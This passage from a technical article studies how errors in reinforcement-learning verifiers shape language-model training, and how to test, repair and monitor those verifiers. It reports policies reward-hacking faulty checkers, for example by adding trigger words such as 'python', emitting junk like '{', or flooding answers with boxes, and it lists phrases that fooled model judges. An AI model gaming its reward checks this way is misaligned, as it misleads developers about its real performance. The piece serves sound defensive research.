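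They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. Some versions of the verifier made random errors. Others rejected correct answers written in a certain format, accepted wrong answers close to the right one, or accepted any response that contained a chosen word. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions:

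| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts relative errors below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
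| Accepts relative errors below 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

**Random errors** mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The two 50% rows have the same $J$, but false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, as the formula for the gap predicts for a policy that is usually right. Qwen had a small difference in the opposite direction.

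A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected answers containing `\[`, a LaTeX marker that Qwen and OLMo both used often, the models stopped writing it and then learned the arithmetic. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a language detector classed as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, even though the verifier had at first rejected nearly every correct answer.

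If a verifier rejects every answer to some type of question, the policy can't avoid the error and can't learn from those questions. False negatives from an ordinary rule-based checker can also lower the trained model's final score. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correcting them raised the score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The words "Certainly" and "python" both earned full reward but led to very different results because of what the models wrote along with them.

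With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one response gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

At the start of training, an ordinary response is right about 20% of the time and earns 0.2 on average, while a response with the trigger word always earns 1. GRPO therefore makes the word more common whether or not the sum is right. Once every response contains it, all the rewards tie and learning stops. When the trigger word is "Certainly", accuracy plateaus at the level the policy has reached by then. When it is "Python", guesses replace the arithmetic, so accuracy collapses and can't recover because the rewards are tied.

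The plateau at 64.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because sampling less randomly from the untrained Qwen model was enough to raise its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

### Why some triggers are worse than others

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier:

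$$C = \frac{\sum_i c_i A_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if response $i$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage computed from correct rewards. A positive value of the expression means responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same question.

They trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the main patterns:

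| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared during training. Presumably the policy learned to produce good ordinary answers before the phrase could spread, since only about a fifth of groups of four would have contained it at first. The two phrases that accompanied correct work both led to plateaus.

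The effect on training also depends on how reliably the trigger earns the false reward. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then recovered but stayed below the level reached with clean training. At 50%, the policies stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally. A policy that learns to do the sums can earn more than the trigger's average reward of 0.5, but no more than the reward of 1 from a trigger that always works.

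The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a verifier harms the trained model. Egashira and colleagues show this most clearly with numeric tolerance. When they stopped the verifier from accepting wrong answers on one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. If the verifier accepts errors on only one side, the policy gets more reward by consistently erring in that direction, whereas tolerance on both sides doesn't favor either direction.

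The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word did no harm. It did much worse with numeric tolerance, probably because it could already get close to the right answer. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.0001, where it levelled off. The cascade that Xin audited uses the same relative tolerance, which accepts errors of up to 0.05 when the answer is 500. That is loose for answers with at least three decimal places.

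The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the experiments covered only one kind of arithmetic and faults that the researchers chose.

### Errors that nobody planted

Unplanned errors can be just as damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judge tended to accept responses that contained only the opening words of an argument and no answer. By the end of the run, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

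Other natural errors stay harmless because the policy can do little to trigger them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2, and that wrong acceptances didn't become more common over 800 steps. Each leak was specific to one problem, so no single trick worked everywhere.

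It is harder to say whether over-accepting verifiers are worse in general. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained a policy against each version. Damage rose more steeply when the verifier accepted too much. Repeat runs with models from two companies showed the same pattern, but the estimates were too uncertain to show how much steeper the rise was.

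The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. Qwen models seem unusually robust to bad rewards in mathematics, so the survey's reassuring findings may not apply to other models.

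### Applying the distinction to the four answer types

Researchers have tested some of the errors from earlier sections in training. For the rest, the likely effect is an inference from the arithmetic experiments and the formula for $J$:

| Error | Can the policy trigger or avoid it? | Likely effect | Tested in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number: the tolerance is too wide | Yes, by approximating | Plateau, or collapse in some models | Yes, on arithmetic |
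| Number: off-by-one answers pass if the reference is large | Only on questions with large answers | Limited to those questions | No |
| Text: the checker rejects correct wording | Yes, by changing the wording | Delay, or no learning if no correct wording passes | Partly, with planted format rules |
| Text: a list of candidates passes | Yes | Longer lists and less commitment to one answer | Yes, in search agents |
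| Yes or no: half of all guesses pass | No, if the answers are balanced | Slower learning | Not on its own |
| Yes or no: one answer is more common | Yes, by always giving it | The policy stops using the question | Yes, on hospital records |
| Box: the reference is off in a random direction | No | Slower and less precise learning | No |
| Box: references are consistently too large | Yes, by drawing loose boxes | Boxes that are too large | No |
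| Boxes: extra boxes cost nothing | Yes | Flooding | Yes, on photographs and documents |

If a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question counts as a false positive, then a policy that guesses blindly whenever it can't work out the answer has $\rho_+ = 0.5$, so $J = 0.5$. With four options, $J$ rises to 0.75.

Off-by-one errors on large numbers look more like the leaky programming tests than like "python". The policy can't control the size of the reference answer, and if it habitually added one, it would lose reward on every question with a small answer. A dataset of only large numbers would remove that protection.

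IoU is a graded score, so $J$ doesn't apply to it directly. The closest training evidence is the run in *One RL to See Them All* with a fixed IoU threshold of 0.5. Its later decline resembles the effect of a wide numeric tolerance on some models, but the comparison is loose because the reward was still graded above the threshold.

An annotator's mistake affects every rollout for a question in the same way. If the reference box is three pixels too far left, GRPO rewards the rollouts that are also too far left. Over thousands of questions, mistakes in random directions should roughly cancel out, because the image doesn't show which way the annotator missed. A habit of leaving a margin around every object won't cancel out, because it is a one-sided error like the half-range of accepted numbers, and a policy can learn to match it by drawing every box a little too large.

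## Testing and repairing a verifier

An exploitable error may waste a whole training run if the developer doesn't find it until afterwards, but only a few minutes if the developer finds it before training. The verifier is an ordinary program, so the developer can test it by writing sample answers, deciding which ones deserve credit and comparing those decisions with the verifier's output. Rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning, as in Xin's audit, reveals false negatives. To find false positives, the developer needs wrong answers of the kind that a policy might happen to produce.

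### Searching for wrong answers that pass

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to three verifiers with deliberate faults:

- a mathematics verifier that took the first number in a response as the answer to an arithmetic question;
- a JSON verifier for calls to tools that send emails, schedule events or run searches, which checked only that the required fields were present;
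- a code verifier for short functions, such as reversing a string, which ran only the tests that the policy could see and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text.

Ray's program altered template responses to produce, for example, a correct number followed by a wrong final answer, or a tool call with the same field twice. It then ran each response through the faulty verifier and a stricter one, and recorded where they disagreed. Over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

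Ray also added the missing checks one at a time:

| Verifier | Check added | Wrong answers accepted afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | None | 83.3% |
| | The response must mark its final answer | 23.3% |
| | Final answers must not contradict each other | 23.3% |
| | Tighter number matching | 0% |
| JSON | None | 87.4% |
| | Correct tool name | 74.8% |
| | Correct argument values | 37.4% |
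| | No extra fields | 24.8% |
| | No repeated fields | 12.4% |
| | Nothing in the response except the JSON object | 0% |
| Code | None | 55% |
| | The function must return the exact value | 26% |
| | Hidden tests | 0% |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the checks and the mix of test cases. The contradiction check removed nothing, but might have removed a lot if it had come before the marker. The JSON rates fall in steps of about one-eighth, and Ray lists eight kinds of alteration, so the check on argument values probably looks best because it catches three of the eight.

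The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ray wrote the strict verifiers to fix these particular faults, and the JSON and code cases in the table include no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored 0% on them.

Ray then tried existing software on some of the same cases. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the correct value somewhere in the prose but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they were really wrong depends on what the prompt required. A verifier built on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60. Both verifiers accepted all 40 correct responses, so the SymPy verifier's extra strictness didn't make it reject any correct responses in these cases. Ray nevertheless presents the difference as a tradeoff, because the SymPy verifier accepted 40 responses in total and Math-Verify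 accepted 50. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A test report should therefore include the share of answers that the verifier could parse.

Ray tested whether optimising for reward would lead to these faults, using two simple optimisers that choose among templates. With the faulty mathematics verifier, one optimiser reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and accuracy were both 0.76. In another test, 98 of 100 searches took at most two attempts to find a wrong tool call that passed. Two random picks would do as well if 87% of the wrong calls pass.

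The study tested planted faults on toy problems without a language model, so it can't show how often a real policy would find such errors. But everything ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU, which shows that a developer can look for them with little compute.

### Test cases for each answer type

A few dozen test cases catch most of the coding errors described so far. They should run through the whole pipeline, including extraction and routing, because a correct comparison doesn't help if the answer reaches the wrong verifier.

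**Numbers**

| Reference | Answer | Expected verdict | Fault that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | Accept | Comparing strings |
| `10^3` | 1000 | Accept | A parser that can't evaluate powers |
| 0.33, rounded from one third | 1/3 | Accept | A tolerance smaller than the rounding error |
| 0.0005 | 0 | Reject | An absolute tolerance that is too wide |
| 2015, a year | 2016 | Reject | A tolerance on a label |
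| 10,000, a count | 10,001 | Reject | A relative tolerance on a count |
| Any number | inf | Reject | A tolerance that grows with the answer |

Some verdicts are a matter of policy, and the developer has to decide them before running the test. For example, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 1.3% as a correct answer that a checker might wrongly reject when the reference is 1.27%. The relative error is 2.4%, so a 1% tolerance would reject it. Whether that is a fault depends on how much precision the question asked for.

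**Short texts**, with exact match after normalisation

| Reference | Answer | Expected verdict | Fault that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Café Royal | `\text{The Café Royal.}` | Accept | A missing normalisation step |
| sodium chloride | NaCl | Accept | A missing alias |
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | Reject | Deleting "A" as an article |
| Paris | not Paris | Reject | Substring match |
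| Paris | Paris, London | Reject | Substring match or a low F1 threshold |

**Yes-or-no values**

| Reference | Answer | Expected verdict | Fault that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | No. | Accept | Routing Booleans to the numeric verifier |
| true | False | Reject | Converting text with Python's `bool` |
| false | I don't know | Reject | Searching for "no" inside other words |
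| false | Maybe | Reject | Treating everything except "yes" as "no" |
| false | An empty answer | Reject | Converting text with Python's `bool` |

**Bounding boxes**, using the two surveillance cameras at [550, 34, 570, 54] and [315, 134, 324, 141], except in the last two rows

| Objects in the reference | Answer | Expected score | Fault that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first camera | [551, 34, 571, 54] | About 0.90 | Comparing strings |
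| The first camera | [590, 74, 610, 94] | 0 | Multiplying two negative side lengths |
| Both cameras | Both boxes in the opposite order | 1 | Pairing boxes in the order listed |
| Both cameras | Both boxes and eight stray ones | Well below 1 | Not counting extra boxes |
| None | An empty list | 1 | Dividing zero by zero |
| One object from pixel 100 to 300 each way, in an image 1,200 pixels square | [83, 83, 250, 250] | 1 | Leaving the reference in pixels |

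Another useful test is to score a single fixed answer, such as 0, "yes", an empty string or a box around the whole image, against every question in the dataset. If any such answer earns more reward than expected from a guess, the policy could learn to give it every time.

The last test before training is to check a sample of the untrained policy's answers by hand. If the verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false positive rate for such answers is probably below 1%. But the sample can't include tricks that the policy hasn't learned yet.

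### Asking a model about rejected answers

Rule-based verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so one repair is to have a language model recheck the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this. It reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and outputs only "True" or "False".

They began by measuring the problem. Two larger models rechecked 226,000 answers to Big-Math questions that a widely used checker had rejected, and agreed that 38.5% were correct. (The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all responses, but it applies only to the rejected ones.)

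Adding TinyV to the rule raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.6 points for one 7-billion-parameter policy and by 2.8 for another, and lengthened each training step by about 6%. But one benchmark, the team's own HardVerify-Math, consists of 250 questions selected because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them. On the other three, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also ones on which the rule had rejected correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller on a dataset whose answers are plain numbers.

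Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, built a similar hybrid from Math-Verify and an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% but increased training time by 25.7%. It probably slows training more than TinyV does because the model reasons before it gives a verdict. Xu and colleagues tried a version that reasons first and found it too slow to be practical.

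Both designs are cascades, so they accept every wrong answer that either part accepts. In Huang and colleagues' tests on their main training dataset, about 7% of the answers that the rule rejected were correct. The model recognised half of these, and 70% of the answers it accepted were correct. Out of 1,000 rejected answers, it would therefore accept about 35 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. The wrong ones matter most if the policy can learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

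### Why model-based verifiers accept wrong answers

A rule-based verifier accepts an answer only after a calculation or comparison succeeds, so it normally rejects a lone "{". A language model verifier can accept one, because it gives a verdict on any text and any feature of the text can shift that verdict. Developers also train and test it mostly on real attempts at an answer, so its accuracy on those is a poor guide to how it handles junk. A policy produces some junk over a long training run, and training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

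Huang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their reasoning model to be a better verifier. The verifier's precision on answers that the rule had rejected rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall rose from 49% to 62%. But when it was used to train a policy, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while the policy's true accuracy fell. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule alone.

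They then tried such tricks on many verifiers directly, using 471 questions. The table gives the share of wrong answers that passed:

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Meaningless text | Openings such as "I know the answer is correct" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning model, 1.5B, before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
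| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The verifier model was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, but the policy in the hybrid run never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to discover how, so one run without exploitation doesn't prove that a verifier is safe.

They attribute xVerify's resistance partly to the fact that it gives a verdict straight away, whereas a model that reasons first can be misled by text in the answer. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters also resisted well, so the output format can't be the whole explanation.

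General-purpose models can accept too many wrong answers even when the responses contain no tricks. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on about 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics answers, 45% of them correct. When the verifiers read the full response and gave a short verdict, a general 7-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of the correct answers, and the most accurate specialised verifier accepted 85%. Their overall accuracies were 84% and 91%, which implies that the general model accepted about 25% of the wrong answers and the specialised one about 4%. If its errors were independent, the general model would accept at least one wrong answer in 90% of groups with eight wrong answers.

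Training a judge on the tricks that fool it partly repairs it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tokens that made the repaired judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

### A more accurate verifier may not train a much better policy

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers of various sizes on about 43,000 labelled responses. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, judged 96.9% of the test set correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Much of that gap comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify, a mathematics library, isn't built for. On mathematics alone, the smallest verifier scored 94.6% and Math-Verify 86.7%.

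As a reward, xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. They report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to add a `\boxed{}` so that their answers would pass. One likely reason for the small gain is that this left few false negatives for a better verifier to correct. xVerify also requires running another model on every answer, and its smallest version took about 40 seconds for 200 answers.

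The gain may be larger elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues trained with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% when they used the rule alone. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the verdicts of GPT-4o, their trusted judge. AIME has only 30 questions, so the average gain from xVerify is still uncertain.

### Graded scores from a verifier's confidence

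For longer text answers, a model can return its confidence instead of a hard verdict. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, a paper at the ACL 2026 conference, train a 7-billion-parameter verifier for this. The reward is the probability that the verifier assigns to the verdict "correct":

$$r = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reference, answer})$$

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this verifier outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. The result shows that the reward is usable for training, but the lead may not come from the grading, because the larger model hadn't trained on the same kind of questions.

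The preprint *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025) compares graded and binary scores from the same verifier under three training algorithms. On college exam questions, accuracy was 31.2% with graded scores and 27.3% with binary scores under one algorithm, 30.0% and 28.1% under another, and 29.0% and 29.1% under the third. On mathematics the choice made almost no difference, presumably because most graded scores were close to the binary ones. The verifier was trained on judgments from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also marked the test answers, so any bias the two models share could have inflated the policy's results.

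The preprint also reports that as the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy on the exam questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with a rule-based reward and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with a model-based one. But the rule accepted an answer only if it contained the entire reference, and the mathematics references averaged between 34 and 54 words. This is a good argument against substring matching for long references, but not against rules in general.

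A confidence score of 0.6 means that the verifier is unsure, not that the answer is 60% right. GRPO would also magnify small differences in confidence, as it does small differences in IoU. Su and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach keeps the faulty verifier and adjusts the update. With $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ again standing for its false positive and false negative rates, the corrected reward is

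$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_+}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the verifier's score of 0 or 1. With $\rho_+ = 0.1$ and $\rho_- = 0.3$, an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. A correct answer then averages $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.17 = 0$, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The correction divides by $J$, so a poor verifier makes the corrected rewards large and noisy. At $J = 0.2$, the rewards for accepted and rejected answers differ by 5. The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it out, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. Normalisation cancels out negative marking for the same reason.

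Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, also use a version of the correction that needs only the false negative rate. That rate is enough because weighting accepted answers by $\rho_-$ and rejected ones by $-(1-\rho_-)$ makes correct answers average 0 and wrong ones average $-J$, so the update still favours correct answers. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small model. When they planted false negatives that depended on format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule.

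Both versions assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. That assumption fails when the verifier's errors coincide with the policy's own mistakes. Suppose the dataset wrongly stores 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, and the policy answers 398 in five rollouts and the correct 408 in three. The verifier accepts the five wrong answers and rejects the three right ones. A correction that uses average error rates can change the gap between their rewards, but it still ranks 398 above 408.

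Zhu and Kang tested this case by using a model's own wrong answers as references. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the references worked. They found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

### What to log during training

The average reward can rise because the policy is improving or because it has found a fault, so the log needs measurements that separate the two. The average score for each answer type comes first, and each type also has its own warning signs:

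| Answer type | Also log | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Average signed error, and the share of answers that pass only because of the tolerance | Errors drift to one side, or more answers rely on the tolerance |
| Short text | Number of words in the answer | Answers grow longer while exact match stays flat |
| Yes or no | Share of "yes" answers beside the share of "yes" references | The two move apart |
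| Bounding box | Boxes per object, and predicted area divided by reference area | Either ratio keeps rising |

Parse failures, crashes and timeouts should be counted separately for each answer type. A sudden rise may mean that the policy has changed its output format or that a software update has broken the parser.

A stricter second verifier should check a sample of accepted answers at regular intervals. It can use exact match for numbers and text, and one-to-one matching with a penalty for unmatched boxes for bounding-box answers. Huang and colleagues instead used a strong model to check responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A smaller sample can still catch a spreading exploit. If 5% of accepted answers use the exploit, a sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. A steady gap between the two verifiers' scores is normal because the stricter one rejects some correct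 answers, but a widening gap is a reason to stop and read the responses. The second verifier's scores should not be part of the reward, or the policy will start to adapt to that verifier too.

Early detection matters because a better verifier may not undo what the policy has already learned from a faulty one. Gupta and Joshi describe a follow-up to the "python" experiments in which a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one at intervals. To prevent collapse, the perfect verifier had to be used on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger.

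A sample of rejected answers also helps, because it reveals false negatives. With both samples, the developer can estimate the two error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. They also recommend reporting the training verifier separately from the program that scores the final benchmarks.

The log should record the verifier's version and settings, including the extraction rule, tolerances, normalisation steps and error handling, as well as the weights and prompt if the verifier is model-based. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a recipe for training models in mathematics and code, names version 1.12 of SymPy and version 4.11.1 of a parsing library, and calls this combination crucial for judging whether expressions are equal. Upgrading either library could change the rewards even if the training code stays the same, so the test cases should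 run again after every upgrade.
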